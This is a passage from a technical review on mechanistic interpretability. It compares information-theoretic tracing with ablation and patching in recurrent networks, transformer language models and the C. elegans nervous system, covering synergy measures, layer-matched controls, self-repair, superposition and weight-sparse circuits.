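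A one-unit memory shows how the two explanations fit together. Its state follows $x_{t+1}=ax_t+\text{noise}$, and the variance of its starting value is 100 times that of the noise. After ten steps, the state carries 1.73 bits about the starting value if $a=1$, but only 0.93 if $a=0.9$. Tracing measures how much information is lost, and the dynamics explain why. When $a$ is below 1, different starting values drift towards the same fixed point while new noise keeps arriving.

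The two explanations differ more when an experimenter intervenes. The equation specifies what the unit will do from any state, including states that never occurred during the recording. Information measures describe only the states that did occur and how often. A dynamical model can therefore predict the effect of an ablation, if it is accurate for the altered state, while an information trace can only suggest which ablation to try. However, the dynamical model alone does not identify which of the agent's many movements carry the information relevant to the decision.

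### The experiment that would connect them

None of these teams traced stimulus information through every unit of a decision network, moment by moment, and then removed the same units. Proca and colleagues measured synergy in recurrent decision networks but removed units only from feedforward ones. Driscoll and colleagues removed clusters of units they had identified by task variance. Langdon and Engel came closest. They decoded motion in each context and then stimulated the network along the decoder's direction, but they used one direction across the population instead of testing each unit.

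The complete experiment would take little compute. Ten strengths of motion, ten of colour and two contexts give 200 combinations, and an investigator could repeat each with different noise. Measuring state-conditional information at each time step would identify candidate integration and gated units. Removing each candidate, alone and with its cluster, would show whether the network depends on it. Repeating the analysis with directions instead of units would cover networks like Saha and colleagues' tanh network.

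Activation patching would test the gating signal more specifically. The investigator would copy the activity of the suspected context units from a colour trial into a motion trial in which colour and motion conflict. The network should switch to the choice indicated by the colour if those units control the gate, and keep its original choice if they merely vary with context.

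## Tracing and ablation in large language models

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Most such models are transformers, in which every token has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each component reads from this list and adds its output to it, so a component in layer 3 can pass a signal straight to one in layer 20. Information therefore has far more possible routes than in the worm circuit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) reports about 630 million possible connections from one component to another in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with only 144 attention heads.

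### Choosing the units and the stimulus

An attention head's output is a vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small), which makes its information hard to measure. Even if each number had only two states, the vector would have $2^{64}$ possible states. Researchers therefore reduce the output to one number, train a decoder on it, or ablate the head without measuring its information.

Neurons in the feed-forward layers are simpler because each outputs a single number. Mixture-of-experts models replace these layers with many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so an expert can also serve as a unit. A unit can also be a learned feature, which is one pattern in a large dictionary. Investigators train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate a layer's activity by combining a few of these patterns. The approximation is never exact, so a result about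 features depends partly on the dictionary.

Because texts vary in many ways at once, the investigator also has to pick one variable as the stimulus, such as a name, a fact or a task label, and keep the rest of the text constant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the attribute they gave the subject. If both kinds are equally common, the stimulus has 1 bit of entropy.

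In another popular task, indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to". The stimulus is which name appears twice. Researchers usually score the answer by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

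In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied information in several language models without choosing a stimulus to trace. They gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to requests for fiction, and had it generate 100 tokens per prompt. At every token they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they recorded the experts instead of attention heads.

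For each pair of units, they then asked how much the two sizes at one token reveal about the two sizes at the next:

$$I\big(X^1_t,X^2_t;\;X^1_{t+1},X^2_{t+1}\big)$$

Integrated information decomposition splits this quantity into 16 terms, one for each combination of how the pair holds information at the first token and how it holds that information at the next. At each token, the pair can hold the information redundantly, in one unit only, in the other only, or synergistically. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured redundancy by the term that is redundant at both tokens, and synergy by the term that is synergistic at both. They averaged each measure over all the pairs containing a given unit, ranked the units on both averages, and subtracted one rank from the other.

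The middle layers were mostly synergistic, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and in DeepSeek's experts. Published snapshots of Pythia-1B from throughout its training show that the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

Two experiments tested whether the synergistic units matter. In the first, the researchers deactivated units one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in one of five random orders. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model given the same preceding text. In all four models tested, deactivating units in order of synergy changed the probabilities more than deactivating them in random order.

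In the second, they added random noise to the weights of either the most synergistic quarter of the heads, the redundant heads, or random heads, then tested the models on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant heads.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to improve a model by training only half of its heads. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best results. Over five runs per condition, it outperformed training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by 5.0. With supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs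 synergy, while supervised training promotes memorisation. But the two experiments also used different training data, so the learning method may not fully explain the contrast.

### Synergy about the units' own future

These results do not identify integration units in the sense of the worm study. The synergy score measures information about the pair's own next state, so a high score does not mean that a head combines two inputs, such as a name and a fact.

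Recording only the size of the output also discards its direction. If a head outputs $(1,0)$ for Anna and $(0,1)$ for Tom, both vectors have length 1. The recorded size then carries 0 bits about the name, although the output carries 1 bit that a later unit can easily read. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that size is a simplification. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of models' tendency to flatter or agree with their users, found a head that mattered when ablated but did not stand out on any of six simpler measures, including the size of its output.

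A more serious difficulty is one that also affected Proca and colleagues' measure: two units that never interact can get a high synergy score. The study defines redundancy as Williams and Beer do, by averaging the smaller of two specific informations. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe it instead as using the smaller of the two mutual informations. Both versions give the same results in these three cases:

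| Pair of units | Total information | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same bit and keep it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only their exclusive-or stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each holds its own independent bit and keeps it | 2 | 0 | 2 |

(All values in bits.)

The last pair scores twice as high as the exclusive-or pair, although each of its units predicts its own future and doesn't affect the other. Negative values among the other 14 terms keep the total at 2 bits. A head could therefore rank near the top just because its output changes slowly and independently of the other heads.

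Independence would also explain the ablation results, because removing a head should do more damage if no other unit duplicates the information it carries, whether or not the head integrates anything. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the ranking finds hard-to-replace units than that it finds units that combine information.

### Could depth explain the damage?

Synergy varies with depth, so removing the most synergistic heads mainly removes heads from the middle layers. Suppose a model has 24 layers of eight heads, and the 48 most synergistic heads all lie in the middle eight layers. Removing them takes six of the eight heads in each of those layers, while removing 48 at random takes about two from every layer. Removing the synergistic heads would probably do more damage even if synergy had nothing to do with function. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mention no controls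 matched by layer. Removing redundant heads does not provide such a control, because most of them lie in the early and late layers.

In trained classifiers, the relation between information and damage reversed when researchers pooled the layers. Pooling could also mislead in language models, where the middle layers may contain most of the heads that matter for a given answer. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched one head at a time and found large effects in only a handful of middle-layer heads. Patching up to 30 of the top-ranked heads recovered most of the effect on the answer, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. Any score that favours the middle layers could therefore look successful when compared with random heads from the whole model.

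*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Xu grouped together attention heads that tended to focus sharply on a single token in the same texts, then zeroed each group and compared the rise in prediction error with the rise from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

| Model and text | Heads in group | Rise in error, group | Rise in error, random sets | Source of random heads |
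|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | 1.85 | 0.60 ± 0.69 | Same layer |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | 2.69 | 1.47 ± 0.60 | Same seven layers |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | 1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | Whole model |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | 0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | Whole model |

(Errors in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A negative value means that removing the heads helped.)

In the two tests with controls from the same layers, ablating random heads did about a third as much damage as ablating the group in one test and more than half as much in the other. The group's effect was only about two standard deviations above that of the random heads. In the OLMo test with controls from the whole model, the gap was 36 standard deviations. The tests also used different texts, so the choice of controls is not the only cause of this difference. In the OLMo test on artificial text, there was also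 little function to remove, because the intact model predicted the right token only 1% of the time.

Xu's method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. On natural text, it found no groups until Xu sorted the examples by which experts the model had used. The grouping was then well above chance, but removing the 22 heads in the group reduced the error, both on the examples that had revealed the group and on the rest. Units can therefore vary together without helping the prediction.

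Removing some groups of heads does have a larger effect than removing random groups matched by layer. Wang grouped GPT-2's heads by how well each head's output weights line up with another's input weights. One group of 30 contained the five known induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. Fixing all 30 at their average output reduced the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens by 94.7%. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer reduced it by a median of 1.9%, and the five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. This supports localisation to a group, including heads that have little effect when removed alone, though Wang grouped the heads by their weights, not by the information they carry.

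Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used stricter controls, drawing 1,000 random sets of heads and 1,000 sets matched by layer. Huang chose the five most important heads on one set of examples and tested them on another, where their average effect clearly exceeded that of both kinds of control. Huang also identified a common programming error, which is zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output to remove a head. The heads' outputs have already been mixed together at that point, so this removes part of every head rather than one whole head.

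Matched controls can also overturn a result. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of heads selected using various scores in a model that reads images and text. Some sets did better than all 20 random sets matched by layer, but others did worse than most of them.

The decisive test of the synergistic core would compare the most and least synergistic heads within each layer. Nobody seems to have run that test or independently replicated the original study. Riedl and Rosas restate the study's findings without repeating its experiments, and Rosas co-wrote it. They note that the study measures synergy only between pairs of units, and that claims about synergy depend on the chosen parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure.

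### Other uses of information decomposition

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports that groups of three heads in GPT-2's first layer are redundant, which agrees with the larger study's finding of redundancy in early layers. Its figures for the language model BERT are less convincing. Nearly every pair of first-layer heads had a mutual information of 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. An estimate from 500 inputs cannot exceed that value, so the uniformity may come from the estimator.

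*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) does specify a stimulus. It compares each head's response to an image and a text with its response to altered versions of them, and sorts the heads into visual, language and synergy types. This is closer to a search for integration units, because the image and text arrive through separate inputs. According to the paper, however, its synergy score is not true synergy and can be negative. The paper also uses "redundant" for heads that carry little information of any kind, not for heads that share information.

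Researchers have also applied the decomposition to a model's written reasoning. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, treat each paragraph of reasoning as a source and the final answer as the target. If one step computes $3x$, the next computes $2y$ and the answer is $3x+2y$, the two steps are synergistic. If a step repeats an earlier calculation, it is redundant. They score how repetitive step $S_i$ is, given all the earlier steps $S_{<i}$, by

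$$\text{Red}-\eta\,\max(\text{Unq}_{S_i},\,\text{Syn}),\qquad \eta\ge 1$$

The score identified redundant steps in an annotated dataset with accuracy over 10 percentage points higher than that of measures based on text similarity or information gain. In three models, the overall repetitiveness of a solution to a school mathematics problem correlated with its length, at 0.91, 0.95 and 0.73. These results concern the text a model writes, and the method does not locate the computation in any part of the network, because a paragraph can contain information about the answer even if the model computed the answer earlier.

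### Circuits found by intervention

Most of what researchers know about specific functions in language models comes from patching and ablation, without any measure of information. The best-known example is the circuit of 26 attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, S-inhibition heads then steer attention away from that name, and name mover heads copy the other name to the output. The S-inhibition heads work much like a gating signal, although the signal they send carries information about the stimulus.

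Researchers use path patching to find out which attention heads influence each other. They alter one head's output, record how this changes a second head, and insert only that change into a normal run. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a version of this method to heads involved in logical deduction. This version lets the components between the two heads respond as usual, so a strong effect does not prove that one head directly affects the other.

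Patching tests whether a model uses information, while a decoder shows only that the information is present, as *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a case where presence and use differed. Removing 130 heads that respond to repetition lowered a model's accuracy on a task without degrading the measured representation of the task's concept.

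Ablation also shows how unevenly models rely on their attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which removing 70–90% of BERT's heads caused little loss in performance, and a translation model kept 92% of its performance with 17% of its heads remaining. Some heads with easily readable attention patterns were dispensable, and some critical heads had obscure patterns.

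The closest thing to a direct comparison of synergy and patching is by Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They took ten heads from the name circuit and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of active and ablated heads. For each head they then looked at how much switching it on improved the answer, given which of the other nine were active. If $\pi$ is the gain when all the others are off,

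$$U=\text{smallest gain},\qquad R=\pi-U,\qquad S=\text{largest gain}-\pi$$

where $U$, $R$ and $S$ stand for unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Unlike the Shapley value, this separates the copy case from exclusive-or. If a correct output scores 1 and a guess scores 0, each copy has $R=1$ and $S=0$, while each exclusive-or unit has $R=0$ and $S=1$.

| Head | Role | Gain alone ($\pi$) | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
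|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

(Effects on the logit difference. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 contribute nothing useful alone but help when combined with certain other heads, so a search that patches one head at a time could miss them. However, the gain from a head alone measures the effect of restoring it after removing all ten, whereas a standard ablation removes one head from an intact model.

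Aghilar and colleagues say that redundancy dominates in pairs of heads with the same role, but their averages for name movers show more synergy (0.27) than redundancy (0.17). More importantly for tracing, they decompose the effects of ablation and do not use the information in the heads' activity. Nobody yet seems to have ranked heads by their information about a chosen stimulus and compared that ranking with the results of patching the same heads.

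### Self-repair

Such a comparison would also have to account for self-repair, in which later units compensate for part of the loss after an earlier one is ablated. In the name circuit, ablating the name movers makes backup heads contribute more, while heads that normally lower the correct name's logit lower it less. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference, and removing it makes later units add 2 more than usual. The measured loss is then 2, so ablation shows only half of the head's normal contribution.

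This could happen in two ways. A backup unit might switch on only when something is missing. Or a later unit might always counteract the earlier one, so that removing the earlier unit leaves nothing to counteract. Ahmad and colleagues tested the second explanation in four models that judged statements true or false.

In each model, they found one or two core neurons that carried much of the verdict. They varied the core's signal in steps from its normal value ($\lambda=1$), through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda=0$), to its value for the opposite statement ($\lambda=-1$) and beyond. At each step, they measured how much other units supported the verdict.

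| Model | Verdict score, intact | Score with core swapped ($\lambda=-1$) | Contribution of one opposing neuron, normal → after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.78 | 3.67 | −0.10 → +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.50 | 4.38 | −2.1 → +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.76 | 8.46 | −5.7 → +8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.59 | 5.03 | −1.5 → +3.2 |

(The score adds the logit margins for a true and a false statement. The last column covers the whole range of interventions, some far beyond natural values.)

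Swapping the core lowered each model's score by more than half. A swap both removes the core's signal and reverses it, so if the effect is proportional, removal alone would lower the score by only about a quarter, which is still a large drop for one or two neurons.

The opposing neurons were already working against the verdict before any intervention, and their opposition shrank steadily as the core's signal weakened. Between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=-1$, a unit's contribution was close to a straight line:

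$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. If own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −2, the unit normally contributes −1.5. Removing the core's signal raises this to 0.5, which looks like a repair of 2.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes "counterweights" and the 16 with positive slopes "relays". Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. The proportions may not hold for other units, because the researchers selected units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. They also tested only one kind of question in these models.

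The replacement value matters here too. Suppose a core neuron outputs 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner. Setting it to the average of 5 gives $\lambda=0$ for both. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda=-5$ for the true statement and $\lambda=5$ for the false one, which strongly reverses the signal in the first case and exaggerates it in the second. Later units then respond to a signal the experimenter didn't intend, so zero and mean ablation can give very different measurements of self-repair.

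Constant opposition between heads may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed retrieval heads from Pythia, OPT and Llama models and found that backup heads contributed more and suppressing heads suppressed less. It then blocked only the direct signal from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, but the backup heads contributed no more than usual. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the network, not just to the loss of their direct input.

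Other effects are also easy to mistake for self-repair. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an equal fall in every logit would leave the prediction error unchanged without any repair. When Xu removed nine heads from Pythia on natural text, the logit of the correct token fell by 3.0 but the prediction error rose by only 0.05 nats. Xu attributes the small rise in error to later units that rebuild the missing signal, but a similar fall in the other logits could also explain it.

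Counterweights complicate the comparison between tracing and ablation even without repair. A counterweight that receives the core's output can carry as much information about the truth of a statement as the core. Tracing would then rank both highly, although removing the core worsens the verdict and removing the counterweight improves it. A fair comparison should therefore measure changes in the output in either direction, not only drops in performance.

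To measure repair, an experimenter can ablate a head twice, once while all later units respond freely and once while the suspected backups and counterweights are frozen at their normal values. The difference between the two results shows how much of the head's contribution those units masked. The other later units are left free because a head that works through other heads would appear to have no effect if every later unit were frozen.

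## How trained networks differ from the worm's wiring

Every worm has an AIYL neuron, so an investigator who finds that AIYL integrates two salt signals in one worm can check for this in others. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies names, but that role is known only for one trained model. If someone trained GPT-2 small again from different starting weights, layer 9 would still have a head with that number, but it would not necessarily copy names.

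### Finding the same unit again

*C. elegans* neurons are identifiable and consistent across animals, and their connections are largely the same, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. To identify neurons in recordings, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used worms with fluorescent labels and compared each neuron's colour, position and size with an atlas. They recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head across 113 animals, though some dim or crowded cells were hard to tell apart.

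Hidden units, unlike the worm's neurons, have no names that identify them from one network to the next. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 20 units therefore has $20!$, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$, equivalent arrangements. Even if two training runs learned identical units, those units would almost certainly be in different positions, so an investigator has to match them by what they do.

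Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, matched neurons in five GPT-2 small models trained from different starting weights, using a method from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in another model whose activity correlated most closely with its own over 5 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons together, and counted a match if more than 0.5 remained. On average, 4.7% of neurons had a match after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. At 300,000 steps, a threshold of 0.4 gave 11.3% and a threshold of 0.6 gave 2.4%. The unmatched neurons' functions may still recur across models, because a function performed by one neuron in one model can be spread over several in another.

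Setting the matched neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. If this holds up, the neurons that recur also matter most. But the others make up about 94% of the total, so the small effect of disabling them all is surprising enough to need replication.

Bali and colleagues trained 26 designs of small language model up to 50 times each and compared their attention heads. They recorded each head's attention to each token in 100 prompts, then looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

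A similarity of 0.70 is the cosine of the angle between two attention patterns, not the share of heads that recur. Attention is never negative, so even quite different patterns can score high. For example, a head that splits its attention 50–50 between two tokens and one that splits it 90–10 have a similarity of 0.78. The measure also covers only where a head reads from, not what it copies.

Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match, which complicates tracing because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the most synergy there. In deeper layers, ablating the less repeatable heads also tended to cause more damage, although the correlations were small and noisy.

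Coarser features recur more reliably across training runs. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads that write to it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly the same stage of training in every run of Pythia-14M. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the same large-scale organisation in four small models trained from different starting weights. A claim about a type of unit is therefore more likely to hold in another network than a claim about a particular unit.

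### The same task with one head or five

The number of units a function depends on can change between training runs of a language model, as it can in the recurrent networks described earlier. *The price of knowing how a network computes* examines ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in their random seed. The models perform indirect object identification with 91–99% accuracy. To find which attention heads carry the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their outputs on a prompt with a different repeated name. They counted a set as sufficient if the model then gave the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

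| Heads in the smallest sufficient set | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. Larger models also vary in how many heads they need. Among three models from the same family that recall countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, the one with 1.5 billion parameters needs two heads, and those with 0.5 and 3 billion need three.

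The heads can also change during a single run. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training, but the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Some changes in the size of the smallest set happen only because a success rate crosses the 90% threshold, but a fall to 29% shows a redistribution of the work that accuracy alone did not reveal.

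The method of comparison can also create apparent agreement. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then compared the ten highest-scoring heads in a dense model with those in a sparse one. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either, was 0.67, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing eight heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the procedure broke ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03. Most of the agreement had come from the numbering, which is arbitrary across separately trained networks.

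### Three features in two neurons

A single neuron may also be the wrong unit to trace, because neurons in language models often respond to an unpredictable mixture of things. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes one proposed cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It stores each feature as a pattern, or direction, across many neurons. With more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap.

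Suppose two neurons store three features, and exactly one feature is active at a time, each equally often:

$$A=(4,1),\qquad B=(-3,3),\qquad C=(-1,-4)$$

The next layer has one ReLU unit, called a reader, for each feature, and the reader's weights are the numbers in that feature's pattern. When A is active, for example, A's reader outputs $4\times4+1\times1=17$. The totals for B and C are −9 and −8, so their readers output 0.

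Each neuron takes a different value for each feature. Either neuron alone therefore carries the full 1.58 bits about which feature is active, as in the copy case, and the network ought to be able to lose one of them. Setting a neuron to zero shows otherwise:

| Active feature | Strongest reader, intact | First neuron at 0 | Second neuron at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A (17) | B (3) | A (16) |
| B | B (18) | B (9) | B (9) |
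| C | C (17) | C (16) | B (3) |

Removing the first neuron makes the network misclassify A as B, and removing the second makes it misclassify C as B. The remaining neuron still carries all the information, but not in a form that the readers can use. Mean ablation gives the same result here because each neuron's average is zero. Recording only whether each neuron is positive would make the first neuron look like a detector for A, although it also supplies half of B's signal.

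Measurements along the features' directions are easier to interpret. A's reader is above zero only when A is active, so it carries all the information about whether A is present and none that distinguishes B from C. Removing A's direction from the activity erases A completely. The network still identifies B and C, but they weaken from 18 and 17 to 13.2 each because their directions overlap with A's. In a larger network, such damage to other features could make the removed feature look more important than it is. Superposition also depends on features rarely occurring together. If A and B are both active, their readings drop to 8 and 9, and if all three are active, the patterns cancel and every reader gives 0.

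Researchers do not know the directions in a real network in advance, so they usually learn them with a sparse autoencoder, which can separate concepts that single neurons mix. But the resulting circuits depend partly on the dictionary the autoencoder learns, and they can be too large to localise a computation usefully. Gao and colleagues cite some with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Learned features do not solve the matching problem either, because, as Bali and colleagues note, sparse autoencoders do not produce one canonical set of concepts even when they reconstruct the activity accurately.

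Searching for a few directions tied to one task, as Saha and colleagues did in recurrent networks, avoids the large dictionary. But a flexible search can fit chance patterns in the recorded trials, so the directions need to be tested by ablation on new trials.

### Synapses and attention

In the simulated worm, a signal from AIYL to AIZL always takes the same synapse. The phase of the head swing changes how much of the signal has an effect further on, but not the route. An attention head instead works out for each new text which positions will exchange information. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, which are all short lists of numbers. The attention that position $i$ pays to an earlier position $j$ is

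$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

(leaving out a scaling factor), and the head adds up the values $v_j$ in these proportions. Training fixes the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, but $a_{ij}$ depends on the text.

Gao and colleagues describe a circuit small enough to trace completely, which a model trained on Python code uses to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to either kind of opening quote, while another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening quote, wherever it is, and copies its type.

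If the opening quote is the third token in one text and the twelfth in another, averaging by position will make the information about its type appear spread over many positions. Aligning the texts at the opening quote makes the route look the same every time. The head is a stable unit, although it connects different positions in different texts.

This circuit also contains a gating signal that tracing would miss. If the neuron that detects quotes responds equally to both kinds, it carries 0 bits about which kind is present, but the head still needs its signal to attend to the right position. This signal acts like the sine wave in the worm model, except that it comes from the text instead of an independent rhythm.

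How much information a head transfers can also depend on irrelevant text. In another of Gao and colleagues' circuits, a head estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is a stronger test of a circuit than ablation on the texts used to find it. The failure also shows that the information in a head depends on the mix of text lengths.

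### Training networks to be easier to trace

Gradient training tends to spread information across densely connected units, but a designer can restrict the connections. Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then took 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each task with every other node fixed at its average value.

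Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablation confirmed that each circuit alone could do its task and that removing its few nodes from the intact model severely harmed performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models.

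Sheng and Fu tested something close to integration in one of their sparse models, using proofs that need either a single logical rule or a combination of several. They ablated the nodes that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its component rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. The extra nodes therefore matter mainly when the network combines rules. However, the result comes from one training run, and in smaller comparisons with matched sets of nodes, the damage was more selective on some tasks than on others.

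Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, and they have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became more likely to use the other quotation mark. This result is preliminary, but it offers a way to test circuits in models that are impractical to retrain from scratch.

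Removing weights after training does not bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer, an attention-based image classifier, and measured how much more cleanly its weights divided into clusters than shuffled weights did. This score rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed. But the circuits behind individual classes did not shrink. They averaged 15% of the nodes (about 11,000) in the dense model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models.

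Zhang counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted connections. The pruned circuits do look much smaller when measured by connections, but only because pruning had removed connections everywhere. The two experiments also used different kinds of model, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of when the weights are removed. A plausible explanation is that a network trained with limited connections has to organise its functions around that limit, while pruning only thins out an existing arrangement.

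Zhang also confirmed the circuits by restoring weights instead of removing them. After pruning 70% of the model's weights without retraining, Zhang restored the pruned weights that belonged to the dense model's circuit for one class. This reversed most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did. The circuits are large, but they do contain what each class depends on.

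Modular weights do not guarantee modular functions. Zhang cites image networks trained to have clustered weights. Their circuits for each class were smaller, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular classes. In toy networks with built-in modules, the modules specialised only when they were almost completely separate.

Training with an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights may be an easier way to help match units across runs. When Bali and colleagues did this, attention heads became considerably more repeatable in the deeper models, with hardly any effect on how well the models predicted text.

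### Worm wiring does not fix worm function

Unlike the units of a trained network, the worm's neurons are labelled, but the labels do not determine what each neuron does. Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals by using light to activate one neuron at a time while recording the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs, and 1,310 passed a strict test for a functional connection. Many pairs with a direct anatomical connection showed no functional connection.

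Randi and colleagues also simulated the responses that the wiring diagram predicts, including those along indirect paths. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Agreement remained poor even after they adjusted the sign and strength of every anatomical connection to fit the measurements.

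One reason is that neurons also communicate outside synapses, by releasing molecules that diffuse to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. In normal worms, activating the neuron RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. In an artificial network, every influence passes through a weight that the experimenter can read.

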